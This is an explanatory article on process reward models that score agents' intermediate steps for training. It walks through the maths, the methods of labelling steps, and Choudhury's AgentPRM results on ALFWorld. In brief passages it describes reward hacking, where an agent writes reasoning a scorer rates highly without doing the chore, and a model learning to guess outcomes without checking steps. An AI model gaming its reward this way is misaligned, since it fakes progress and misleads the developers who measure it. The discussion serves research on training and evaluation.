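# Process reward models for agents: judgements of intermediate steps as a training signal for self-improvement

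## What is a process reward model, and why would an agent need one?

A process reward model (PRM) is a model that scores each intermediate step of a longer piece of work by another model. Researchers first built PRMs to check written solutions to mathematics problems line by line, and have since applied them to agents. An agent is a language model that acts over several turns in an environment, for example by calling tools or browsing the web, seeing the result of each action before choosing the next. The usual alternative to a PRM is to score only the finished attempt, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. But an agent's attempt can run to dozens of turns, and a single score at the end gives little information about which turns mattered. Developers hope that scoring every step will let agents improve faster from their own attempts.

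The distinction between judging a process and judging its outcome predates this work on agents. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of scoring model on grade-school word problems. The outcome-supervised reward model (ORM), which Cobbe and colleagues had proposed in 2021, learned only from whether each solution's final answer was right. The process-supervised reward model learned from human annotators, who marked the first step that contained a major mistake. Part of the motive was safety, since Stuhlmüller and Byun, among others, had suggested that optimising for outcomes alone may produce strategies that people find hard to understand. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on harder problems with many more human labels. It found that process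 supervision was clearly better, whereas Uesato and colleagues had found that the two methods gave similar final-answer accuracy.

### A household agent and some vocabulary

ALFWorld, a text game that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, built for research on household agents, makes a convenient example. Each game describes a room in words and sets a chore. One such chore, which Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, uses as an illustration, is "heat mug and put it in cabinet". The agent types a command, the game returns a line of text, and the agent types another. If a command fails or changes nothing, the text is "Nothing happens". Some test rooms have layouts that never appeared in training, so the agent has to search for the mug, and in Choudhury's set-up it has 30 moves. A successful attempt could run like this:

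1. go to drawer 1 (it is closed)
2. open drawer 1 (it is empty)
3. go to countertop 1 (a mug is there)
4. take mug 1 from countertop 1
5. go to microwave 1
6. heat mug 1 with microwave 1
7. go to fridge 1 (a pointless detour)
8. go to cabinet 1 (it is closed)
9. open cabinet 1
10. put mug 1 in cabinet 1

The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. A *step* is one turn of the agent, made up of its reasoning and the command it issues. In a mathematics solution, a step is one line of reasoning. The *trajectory* is the full record of the attempt, including observations, actions and the result. A *rollout* is a run of the policy from some point to the end of the task. It can begin at the start of the game or partway through, such as after step 4, when the agent is holding the cold mug.

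The *outcome reward* in ALFWorld is 1 if the hot mug ends up in the cabinet and 0 otherwise. Success requires completing the full instruction (*Multi²*, 2026), so a hot mug on the wrong shelf scores 0. A program can check this in ALFWorld. Where no program can, developers may train an *outcome reward model* (ORM) to predict whether a finished attempt is good. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines an ORM as a model that takes the task and the whole trajectory and returns one number, and a PRM as one that takes the task, the steps so far and the current step, and returns a number for that step.

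What might that number be? Suppose the agent is holding the cold mug, and the policy goes to the microwave half the time and to the cabinet the other half. Rollouts show that it finishes the chore in 80% of cases after going to the microwave. After going to the cabinet it finishes in 40%, because it sometimes turns back. These percentages are the *action values*, written Q: the chance of eventual success from a state after a given action. The *value* of the state, V, is the chance of success before the agent has picked an action, which is the average of the Qs weighted by the policy's own probabilities:

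V = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

The *advantage*, A = Q − V, which some papers call progress, measures how much the step changed the chance of success. It is +0.2 for the microwave and −0.2 for the cabinet. Q, V and A all depend on which policy continues the attempt. For example, going to the cabinet would have a higher Q under a policy that recovered from it more reliably.

Choudhury defines an agent's PRM as an estimate of Q. Other designs score a step by its advantage or its correctness, and the choice matters once the score becomes a reward. A model called a PRM in the agent literature might have been called an ORM in 2022. The ORM that Uesato and colleagues described that year also made a prediction after every step, and they say a policy that maximised it would maximise the estimated chance of reaching the right final answer, which is very nearly Choudhury's Q. In work on agents, "process"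 usually means that the model scores steps, whether its labels came from people judging steps or from final results.

### What one reward per attempt can teach

Working out which steps of an attempt caused its success or failure is called *credit assignment*. It matters because reinforcement learning changes a policy based on the scores its actions get. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, a positive score on an action shifts the model's parameters to make that action more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely. With one reward per attempt, every step gets the same score. The detour to the fridge becomes more likely because the attempt succeeded, and a good step in a failed attempt becomes less likely.

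GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training method, shows this in numbers. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it to avoid training a separate model of V. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage of attempt *i* = (reward of *i* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token (a word fragment that the language model writes) in attempt *i* then gets that same number. This number is also called an "advantage", as before, but here it applies to a whole attempt. If one of four attempts at the mug task succeeds, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

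| Attempt | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took the mug, heated it, visited the fridge, put the mug in the cabinet | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Took the mug, heated it, left it on a shelf | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Took the mug, put it in the cabinet cold | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Never found the mug | 0 | −0.58 |

If we ignore differences in length and context, we can add up the pushes on each kind of step. Taking the mug occurs in attempts 1, 2 and 3, for a total of about +0.58. Heating it occurs in attempts 1 and 2, for about +1.15. Visiting the fridge is useless, but it occurs only in attempt 1 and so gets the full +1.73, the strongest push of the three.

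This is a smaller problem than it looks, because the error is noise. If visits to the fridge make no difference to the result, then over many groups they will appear about as often in comparable failures as in successes, and the pushes towards and away from them will cancel. As Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action does not change the direction of the expected update. An agent can therefore learn the right behaviour from outcome rewards, given enough attempts. The case for step scores depends on how many attempts that takes, since agents' attempts take a lot of time and compute.

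A group in which all four attempts fail is worse. Every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0, and the only remaining update comes from a term that keeps the policy close to a reference model. Attempt 2, which went wrong only after heating the mug, gets the same advantage as attempt 4. A group in which every attempt succeeds has the same problem, though it matters less there.

Bay and Yearick give the probability of such a silent group as *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*, where *p* is the policy's chance of success on each attempt and *G* is the number of attempts. With groups of four, that is 32% for a task the policy solves one time in four and 81% for a task it solves one time in twenty. On Big-Math, a collection of more than 215,000 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, they put the silent share at 44% for groups of eight. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*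 (2026) reports 69% in 800 logged groups of four from a single training run. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes the same zero updates in agents learning to call tools.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) followed two GRPO variants over several checkpoints and found that performance was lower when every attempt failed on a larger share of problems. This correlation doesn't show that silent groups hold training back, since a weaker model will fail whole groups more often whatever the cause. The arithmetic of group size is more certain. Larger groups help, but by Bay and Yearick's calculation a task with a 5% success rate needs 69 attempts to give 95% of the signal that an unlimited group would give, compared with 11 for a task with a 50% success rate. Making 69 attempts may be practical when each is a single written answer, but it often won't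 be when each is a long session with live tools.

In an extreme case from ALFWorld's development, Shridhar and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning with a reward only for completing the goal. Their agent, which was not a modern language model, had to compose commands token by token, and they estimated its chance of producing a valid ten-token command at about 7 in 10^44. It made no meaningful progress, so they trained it to imitate an expert program instead. Today's language models can write sensible commands from the start, which is why outcome rewards work for them at all.

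In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked human experts to label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent attempts as helpful, neutral or wrong. The label counts give a fair idea of how often a single reward mislabels steps in practice.

| Benchmark | Helpful steps in failed attempts | Wrong steps in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several lookups) | 25.5% | 14.0% |
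| GAIA (web research) | 27.1% | 12.4% |
| BFCL (multi-turn tool calls) | 64.3% | 3.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer-service conversations) | 47.3% | 8.0% |

On these figures, blaming good steps in failures causes much more error than praising bad steps in successes. The first column may be an underestimate, because Fan and colleagues' labelling rule also marks a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier uncorrected mistake, even if the step was sensible in isolation.

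The difficulty grows with the number of turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, puts a typical ALFWorld attempt at 5 to 20 turns and an attempt at SWE-bench, a set of software-engineering tasks, at 20 to more than 100. Zhang estimates in one passage that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse at 100 turns than in a single-turn task, but says elsewhere that no universal multiplier exists, which seems the safer claim. The survey also cites an experiment called RAGEN, in which agents given one reward per episode settled into repetitive, safe behaviour.

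Zhang treats a PRM as one of several methods of credit assignment, which divide a final result among the steps that led to it. This division can be wrong. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *AdaStep* that estimates for a single step are unreliable because the return that follows it also depends on later actions, the environment and the length of the attempt. Their method relies less on a step's estimate when this later randomness accounts for most of the variation. Step scores replace one kind of noise with another, and whether that helps has to be tested.

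### What changes between mathematics and agents

When a model writes a proof, the next state is the old text plus a new line. The text contains everything relevant, so a researcher can go back to any line and have the model continue from there. An agent's next state depends on an environment outside the model. Choudhury stresses that these transitions are unknown in advance and can be random. A web page may have changed since the last visit, or a tool may time out. The agent also observes only part of the environment, so a drawer's contents are hidden until the agent opens it. To replay an attempt from the middle, a researcher has to restore the environment as well as the text, which is easy in a game and may be impossible on a live website.

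An agent's actions can also be irreversible. A model can cross out a wrong line of algebra and carry on, but some of an agent's mistakes can't be undone. Fan and colleagues give the examples of sending an email in error and deleting an essential file. Mistakes in ALFWorld are easier to fix. An agent that puts the mug away cold can take it out again and lose only a few moves. Good results in such a game therefore don't show that a PRM can recognise an irreversible mistake.

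A step can also be valid but useless. Opening drawer 1 was a reasonable way to look for a mug, but it achieved nothing. Mathematics has a milder form of this problem, and Lightman and colleagues let their labellers mark a step as neutral if, for example, it was technically valid but a poor suggestion. Such steps are routine for agents, which often have to try things to find out what the environment contains. Fan and colleagues therefore label reasonable steps with little effect as 0, such as following a valid link that returns an error, to avoid penalising necessary searching. Zhang separates three cases that a judge cannot tell apart if it knows only that the step led nowhere: the agent had enough information and chose badly, it lacked information that no available action could have supplied, or it was right to explore and found nothing.

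An agent's intermediate steps are harder to check for the same reason. A reader can often verify a line of algebra on the spot, but how useful a search query is depends on what it returns.

### Three uses, and two hazards

The simplest use of a PRM is to choose among candidates at run time. In Choudhury's version, the policy drafts several responses at each turn, the PRM scores them, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one. Lightman and colleagues chose among whole solutions in the same way, scoring each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. They did not use the PRM's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions.

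A PRM can also guide a search. Beam search, for instance, keeps the few most promising partial solutions, extends each one, and scores again. This suits mathematics, but Choudhury considers it impractical for agents in external environments, since nobody can list the future states in advance.

The remaining use is to supply the reward in training, and the discussion from here on is about this use because it is the one that changes the policy. This use also covers filtering an agent's own attempts for training data, which Liu and colleagues treat separately. Shao and colleagues already described a form of GRPO that uses a PRM to supply the reward. The PRM scores every step of every attempt in the group, the method normalises those scores against one another, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. If all four attempts at the mug task fail,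 their step scores can still differ, so the policy can still learn something from the attempt that heated the mug.

A PRM's success in selecting steps at run time is weak evidence that it will work as a training signal. When a PRM is used only for selection, a wrong score affects one choice and doesn't change the policy. In training, the update carries the error into later attempts, and thousands of attempts can turn up steps that the PRM overrates.

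*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. A household agent would be reward hacking if it learned to write reasoning and commands that its PRM scored highly but that left the mug on the countertop.

In *self-judging*, the policy or a copy of it provides the training reward. This removes the need for a separate judge, but Zhang warns that a model may systematically overrate its own steps.

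## Where do the step labels come from, and how is the model trained?

Developers train a PRM on scored steps, and the main difficulty is getting the scores. Human experts can score steps, but they are expensive, so most later methods derive the labels from something cheaper, usually the final result of an attempt. The errors in these labels differ by method, and some methods rely on features of mathematics that agents' tasks lack.

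### Human labels

PRM800K, the dataset Lightman and colleagues released with their study, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. Labellers marked every step as positive, negative or neutral. Their instructions defined a neutral step as correct and reasonable, a positive step as one that also made progress towards the answer, and any other step as negative. The paper's main text instead describes neutral as a label for ambiguous steps, such as subtly misleading ones. A PRM for agents would need separate labels for these two meanings, because a sensible search that finds nothing shouldn't get the same label as a misleading step.

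Labelling stopped at the first negative step. From a correct solution, an ORM and a PRM then both learn that every step is fine. From an incorrect solution, both learn that there is a mistake somewhere, but only the PRM learns where. This kept the comparison between the two fair and reduced the labelling work. The rule suits agents less well, since an agent can often recover from a mistake. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong button and then uses the back button to return. If labelling stopped at the wrong click, the PRM would not be trained on the recovery.

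Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that the current PRM rated highly, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. They retrained the PRM between rounds of labelling and used it to choose the next solutions. In smaller experiments that used a large PRM in place of human labellers, they estimated that this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. It also meant that only 14% of the solutions in the dataset ended in a correct answer.

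The PRM is a language model trained on the step labels. At the end of each step, it predicts that step's label much as it would predict the next word, so it can score a whole solution in one pass.

Human labels contain errors too. Labellers could qualify for the main phase by agreeing with the researchers on only 75% of 30 test questions. The labels also cover only the mistakes of the one model that wrote the solutions, and a policy may start making different mistakes as it is trained. Covering those would mean paying for new labels as the policy changes, and for an agent, each label may require someone to understand a long session with unfamiliar tools.

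### Rollouts from each step

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labeller with repeated sampling. It defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure this, a second model, the completer, finished the solution eight times from that step, and a program checked the answers. The *soft* label is the fraction that are correct. The *hard* label is 1 if any of them is correct and 0 otherwise. Both are Monte Carlo estimates, meaning they come from random samples.

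If six of the eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.75. Its standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 8), or about 0.15, so the true chance of success could easily be 0.5 or 0.9. This much noise can hide whether a step helped. In the mug example above, going to the microwave had an advantage of +0.2. If a researcher estimated both Q and V at that step from eight rollouts each, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.22, larger than the advantage itself. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

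Hard labels also lose information about how good a step is. If each continuation from a poor step has a 10% chance of success, at least one of eight will succeed 57% of the time, so the poor step usually gets the same label as a perfect one. Wang, Li and colleagues still trained their PRM on hard labels because it was convenient to have the PRM predict each label as an ordinary word.

The computation needed rises quickly with the length of the attempt. Labelling a 30-step attempt with eight continuations from each step takes 240 continuations, or about 3,500 further actions if each runs to step 30. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the number of continuations with a binary search for the first error. They run continuations from the midpoint of a wrong solution. If any succeeds, they treat the first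 half as correct and search the second half. Otherwise, they search the first half. A 30-step solution then needs about five rounds of eight continuations, or 40 in all. They collected more than 1.5 million labels this way.

An agent, however, may make a mistake at step 5 and still have some chance of recovering until step 20, so continuations from step 10 will sometimes succeed. The search would then settle on step 20, where the chance of recovery ended, and label the mistake at step 5 as correct.

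Agents also need an environment that can return to the middle of an attempt. In *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-level Process Refinement*, Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) had the agent propose its own actions at points along an expert's trajectory. They estimated step rewards by Monte Carlo, compared each new action with the expert's action at the same point, and trained the agent on the resulting pairs of better and worse actions. Their method beat a range of baselines on three agent tasks.

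Even with unlimited rollouts, a step's chance of success is not the same as its correctness. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that a completer can reach a right answer from a wrong step, or a wrong answer from a right one. They trained PRMs on labels from different sources and tested them in two ways. In ProcessBench, the PRM has to find the first error in a mathematics solution or recognise that there is none, and the F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. In the best-of-8 test, the PRM picks one of eight solutions and the researchers check only the final answer.

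| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labellers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Prompted language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors on ProcessBench, despite having the least data. The PRM trained on the larger Monte Carlo dataset scored highest in the best-of-8 test, but only 1.6 points separated the four PRMs, and all scored below simple majority voting (66.2%). Because the best-of-8 differences are so small, the ProcessBench result deserves more weight. Monte Carlo labels were weakest on the hardest problems. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the larger Monte Carlo dataset located 12% of the errors and wrongly flagged errors in almost half of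 the correct solutions. This is probably because the completer often fails on such problems even when it starts from a correct step.

Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and a prompted language model agreed on where the error was, which was about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on these solutions did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the language model's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels.

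The objection has less force if a developer wants the PRM to estimate Q, as Choudhury does. A soft label is then a noisy but unbiased estimate of Q, as long as the completer is the policy being trained. Monte Carlo labels can also work as a training reward. Wang, Li and colleagues used Math-Shepherd's step scores in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH set. PPO with an ORM reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Across two models and both test sets, PPO with step scores beat PPO with an ORM by 0.8 to 2.4 points.

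### Labels from the PRM's own later scores

Xi and colleagues avoid the extra rollouts. Their method is also called AgentPRM but is separate from Choudhury's. They collect 16 complete attempts at each task, and build each step's label from the result of the attempt and the scores that the partly trained PRM gives to later steps. This is a form of temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction using the predictions that follow it.

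Write *M*ₜ for the PRM's current score for step *t*, and δₜ = *M*ₜ − *M*ₜ₋₁ for the change from the previous step. At the last step, the actual outcome replaces the PRM's score. Leaving out discounting, generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds this change to all the later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The label is then Q̂ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁ + Âₜ. Suppose the PRM scores three successive steps 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the next step completes the task. The changes from the middle step onwards are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. With λ = 0.95, the value Xi and colleagues use, the label for the middle step is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.19 + 0.18 = 0.97. If the task had failed at the last step, the label would have been 0.07.

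Both labels are close to the outcome because only two steps remained. If *n* steps remain, the outcome has a weight of λⁿ in the label, and the PRM's own scores make up the rest. In Xi and colleagues' web-shopping task, which allows up to six turns, the outcome's weight at the first turn is at least 77%. In their two games, which allow up to 20 turns, it can be as low as 38%. Labels for short tasks therefore share the weakness of outcome rewards, although the PRM can average out some of the error over many attempts. Labels for longer tasks depend more on the PRM's scores, which may be poor early in training.

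Xi and colleagues also train the PRM to get the differences between successive scores right, and they treat each difference as the step's advantage. This relies on their assumption that the environment is deterministic. Suppose our household agent opens a drawer and happens to find the mug. The score for opening the drawer can't reflect the discovery, because the agent hadn't seen inside. The score for the next step, taking the mug, does reflect it, so that step gets credit for the lucky find. The next step would likewise get the credit or blame whenever a search result or a customer's reply turned out better or worse than expected.

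Rollout-based labels required 1.9 times as many tokens as this method in the web-shopping task and 2.8 times as many in BabyAI, a grid-world game, and gave slightly worse results. The comparison isn't quite fair to rollouts, though, because Xi and colleagues used hard labels, which mark a step as 1 if any of its 16 continuations succeeds, so a step with a 10% chance of success would get a label of 1 in 81% of cases.

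Xi and colleagues mainly tested the PRM as a guide to search. With a 3-billion-parameter policy and the widest search, the agent succeeded on 76.0% of web-shopping tasks, compared with 57.0% for an ORM and 54.5% for a PRM that copied the attempt's result to every step. In TextCraft, a crafting game, the figures were 56.7%, 43.3% and 44.3%. BabyAI scores were closer, at 89.8, 83.7 and 89.1. Each test had 100 tasks or fewer, so differences of a few points mean little, but the web-shopping gap is large. They also used the PRM as a reward for PPO in the two games, and their training curves show steadier improvement than with the other reward models.

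### Rewards hidden in the policy

Another way to score steps needs no step labels at all. Reinforcement learning usually maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this training. For each state *s*, the policy that does this best is

π\*(*a*|*s*) = π_ref(*a*|*s*) × exp(Q(*s*,*a*)/β) / *Z*(*s*)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and *Z*(*s*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and shifts them towards actions with a higher Q. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

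β log [π\*(*a*|*s*) / π_ref(*a*|*s*)] = Q(*s*,*a*) − β log *Z*(*s*)

The last term is the same for every action in the state, so it acts as V(*s*). The log-ratio of the trained model to its reference is therefore an advantage, and anyone who has both models can compute it.

In the microwave example, the action values were 0.8 for the microwave and 0.4 for the cabinet. If the reference model picks each half the time and β = 0.2, the best policy goes to the microwave 88% of the time. Its log-ratio, multiplied by β, is +0.11 for the microwave and −0.29 for the cabinet. The ordinary advantages were +0.2 and −0.2, and the values differ because the penalty raises V from 0.6 to 0.69. The gap between the two actions is still 0.4, so their ranking doesn't change.

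Researchers first used this idea to train reward models for mathematics. They defined an ORM's score for a whole solution as the sum of the log-ratios of the solution's tokens, and trained the ORM only on final results. Each step's reward is its share of that sum. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, a 2025 method by Cui and colleagues in which the reward model also keeps learning from the policy's new attempts. This addresses outdated labels, since new outcome labels are easy to get wherever a program can check the answer.

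These implicit scores don't locate errors very well. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained an implicit PRM on 197,000 outcome-labelled solutions, starting from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It scored 41.5 on ProcessBench, while the starting Qwen3 model scored 63.8 when they asked it to check the steps. Training on outcomes forces the sum of the step scores to be right, but the individual scores can still be wrong.

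Agents also posed a theoretical problem, because the log-ratio equals the step's reward only if the environment is deterministic, as Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*. With random observations, a term for the expected change in V remains, and its size can't be determined from the two models alone. The derivation of the advantage above still holds, because Q already averages over what the environment might do next. Oh and colleagues call this quantity the *progress advantage* and compute it from published pairs of models, such as Qwen3.5-9B and its base version, with no further training.

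Oh and colleagues used this method to choose among eight attempts on four agent benchmarks. With Qwen3.5-9B, the chosen attempt succeeded 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 54.7% for a random choice and 67.5% for always choosing a successful attempt when there was one. ThinkPRM-14B, a trained PRM, reached 54.9%. They picked the best way of combining token scores for each task, which inflates the method's results, but they report that using a single fixed rule still beat the other methods.

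The result assumes that the trained model is close to the optimum of its training objective and that the reference is the model from which its training started. Outsiders can rarely check either assumption, and developers often don't publish the starting model. Oh and colleagues tested the second assumption by training their own agent on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. When they used the true reference model, the progress advantage picked a successful attempt out of 128 for every test puzzle. It beat random choice by only 4.1 points when they substituted an earlier base model.

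Oh and colleagues did not use the progress advantage to train a policy, and doing so could reinforce the policy's mistakes. If earlier training made a bad action more likely, the log-ratio will score that action highly, and rewarding the same policy with this score would make the action even more likely.

### Labels from demonstrations

Choudhury's InversePRM is for developers who have examples of an expert doing the task but no way to check whether a new attempt succeeded. It learns to tell the expert's steps from the policy's, on the principle that a good reward function should rate the expert more highly.

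Choudhury wants a Q that reflects both the current step and what comes later, whereas a simple classifier would judge each step in isolation. A step's immediate reward equals its Q minus the discounted expected Q of the next step. InversePRM therefore feeds the difference Q(*s*,*a*) − γQ(*s*′,*a*′) to the classifier, where *s*′ is the next state, *a*′ is an action that the current policy would take there, and γ is the discount. The expert's transitions have the label 1, and those from all earlier versions of the policy have the label 0. Fitting this classifier gives a Q that can score steps directly.

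Once the demonstrations exist, the labels are easy to produce, but they measure resemblance to the expert. Even a good step is labelled 0 if the policy took it. If the expert takes the same steps in the same situations, the two labels largely cancel out, but a good solution that the expert never uses will score badly. An agent trained this way may therefore have difficulty surpassing its expert.

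### Outcome labels only, or none

Like implicit rewards, TIPS, the method Fan and colleagues propose, gets step scores from outcome labels, but it does so through written reasoning rather than the form of the model. The PRM reads an attempt, reasons in writing, labels each step and then predicts whether the attempt succeeded. Its reward is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise, and GRPO reinforces the whole response accordingly. The PRM gets no direct feedback on whether its step labels are right. Training is meant to strengthen its checking of steps because careful checking should lead to better predictions of the outcome.

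This worked well for mathematics. With 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 63.8 to 77.7 on ProcessBench, and the version that reasons at greater length went from 60.3 to 85.2. The written reasoning was essential. A version that printed only labels gained 0.7 points in the first pass through the data, compared with 13.9 for the version that reasoned first.

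Fan and colleagues also derive a limit on how much the reasoning must reveal about the steps. In bits of information:

information about steps ≥ initial uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty from wrong predictions − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once every step's correctness is known

Suppose that success and failure look equally likely before any reasoning, so there is one bit of uncertainty about the outcome. If the PRM then predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning provides 0.53 bits about the outcome. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if we knew which steps were correct. In mathematics this term is small, because a solution with no wrong steps nearly always has the right answer, so the reasoning must contain at least about half a bit of information about the steps. But an agent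 can fail without taking any clearly wrong step, for example by never looking up a fact it needed. If the last term is above 0.53 bits, the reasoning is no longer guaranteed to contain any information about the steps.

The results for agents fit this account. Fan and colleagues tested TIPS on AgentProcessBench, the human-labelled agent attempts described earlier, by measuring how often the PRM found the first error. Across three Qwen3 models, the average rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points, to at most 49.1%, though one model got worse on questions that need several lookups. In the mathematics experiments, an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept improving at predicting outcomes while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. It had apparently learned to guess the outcome without checking the steps, and a developer who watched only outcome accuracy would have missed the problem.

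A PRM can even be trained without outcome labels. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use a language model's implicit judgements instead. They insert a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the erroneous step, then measure the probability that the language model assigns to these signs. They score several solutions together so that the model can use some as context for others. They then train a PRM to choose the error positions with the highest joint probability.

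On the four parts of ProcessBench, this PRM averaged about 48, compared with 37 for the same language model judging each solution separately. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with about 4.25 hours for human labels on the same set-up, so the method reduces the need for human labels but not for compute. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with the PRM as its reward had an average accuracy about four points higher than with a checked final answer as the reward.

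The danger is that nothing outside the language model corrects its mistakes. For example, Gadetsky and colleagues found that the joint probability could become very high if every solution had its error in the same place, whatever the solutions contained, and they added a correction for this. Other shared errors may be harder to notice. All their experiments were also in mathematics, whereas an agent's PRM would have to judge the effects of actions in an environment that the language model may not know.

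### A complete training loop

A developer still has to use the labels from these methods to train a better agent. Choudhury's AgentPRM does this with a simple loop. The policy and the PRM both start from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, and the first policy has already learned from examples of the task. Each round then goes as follows.

1. *Collect attempts and compute targets.* The current policy plays the training games many times, always from the start. The program files every attempt under each state and action it passed through, where a state is the full history of observations and actions. The target for a step is the average return of all the attempts filed under it, scaled to between 0 and 1. This avoids returning the game to a midpoint, which makes it much easier to run than rollouts from each step.

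2. *Fit the PRM.* The PRM learns to predict the target Q̂ by minimising the soft cross-entropy loss, −[Q̂ log Q + (1 − Q̂) log(1 − Q)]. For a target of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the PRM also predicts 0.75.

3. *Update the policy.* The policy drafts pairs of responses to states from the stored attempts, and the PRM ranks them. A method called online DPO (direct preference optimisation) makes the preferred response more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the one from the previous round, because the PRM learned from that policy's attempts and may be unreliable elsewhere.

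4. *Repeat.* The new policy collects new attempts, and a new PRM learns from them.

The targets are noisy. Histories diverge quickly, and Choudhury notes in another experiment that far fewer states were visited several times than once. For a step visited once, the "average" is the result of a single attempt. The loss function partly compensates by averaging over similar steps during training. If six of eight similar steps have a target of 1 and two have a target of 0, the PRM's best common prediction is 0.75. How well this works depends on which steps the PRM treats as similar.

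Choudhury tested the policies on ALFWorld rooms with layouts that were not in the training set.

| Policy | AgentPRM | AgentPRM, choosing among 16 responses each turn | InversePRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training with a PRM | 64.9% | 67.9% | 64.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% | 82.8% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% | 86.6% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% | – |

With the same prompt and no training, GPT-4o scored 65.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76.1%. A 3-billion-parameter model overtook both, which is notable even though they are now old models. The agent also went from using 14.9 actions per game to 12.7 after round 3.

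The percentages are based on 134 test games, so small differences in the table don't mean much. The gain from round 2 to round 3 is three games, and InversePRM's lead after round 2 is one game. The gain from 64.9% to 85.8% is 28 games, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

It is unclear how many attempts these results required. Choudhury first describes the AgentPRM experiment as using 10,000 attempts per round, but later attributes the same 73.9% and 85.8% to 70,000 attempts when comparing it with InversePRM. With 3,257 training games, that is about three attempts per game or about 21, which would make a large difference to the quality of the targets. The higher number seems more likely, since Choudhury's other runs with 10,000 attempts were unstable or over-optimised the PRM.

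The uncertainty also makes it unclear whether InversePRM needed less data than AgentPRM to do better in the first round. InversePRM used 10,000 expert demonstrations and 10,000 of the policy's own attempts. That is far less data than AgentPRM used if it had 70,000 attempts, but more if it had 10,000. Either way, InversePRM got more from the demonstrations than direct imitation, which scored 63.4%. It did not surpass the expert, a larger model that had learned with help from GPT-4o and scored 91.0%.

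In the first round, the policy may have needed better exploration more than better labels. Choudhury kept the same PRM and changed only the situations or responses the policy learned from. Taking half of the states from the expert's attempts raised the peak success rate from 73.9% to 82%. Adding a few prompt lines that encouraged the agent to try different strategies raised it to 84%. The PRM could evidently recognise better actions than the policy was proposing.

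None of these runs has a matched baseline that uses only outcome rewards. Choudhury compares AgentPRM with prompted models, imitation and InversePRM, but not with the same 3B model trained on the same number of attempts by an outcome-only method such as GRPO. AgentPRM's targets come entirely from final results, so such a method could have learned from the same information. The improvement over the starting policy shows that the loop works, but we don't know how much of it came from scoring individual steps and how much from further practice at the game.

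## What should a step's score measure?

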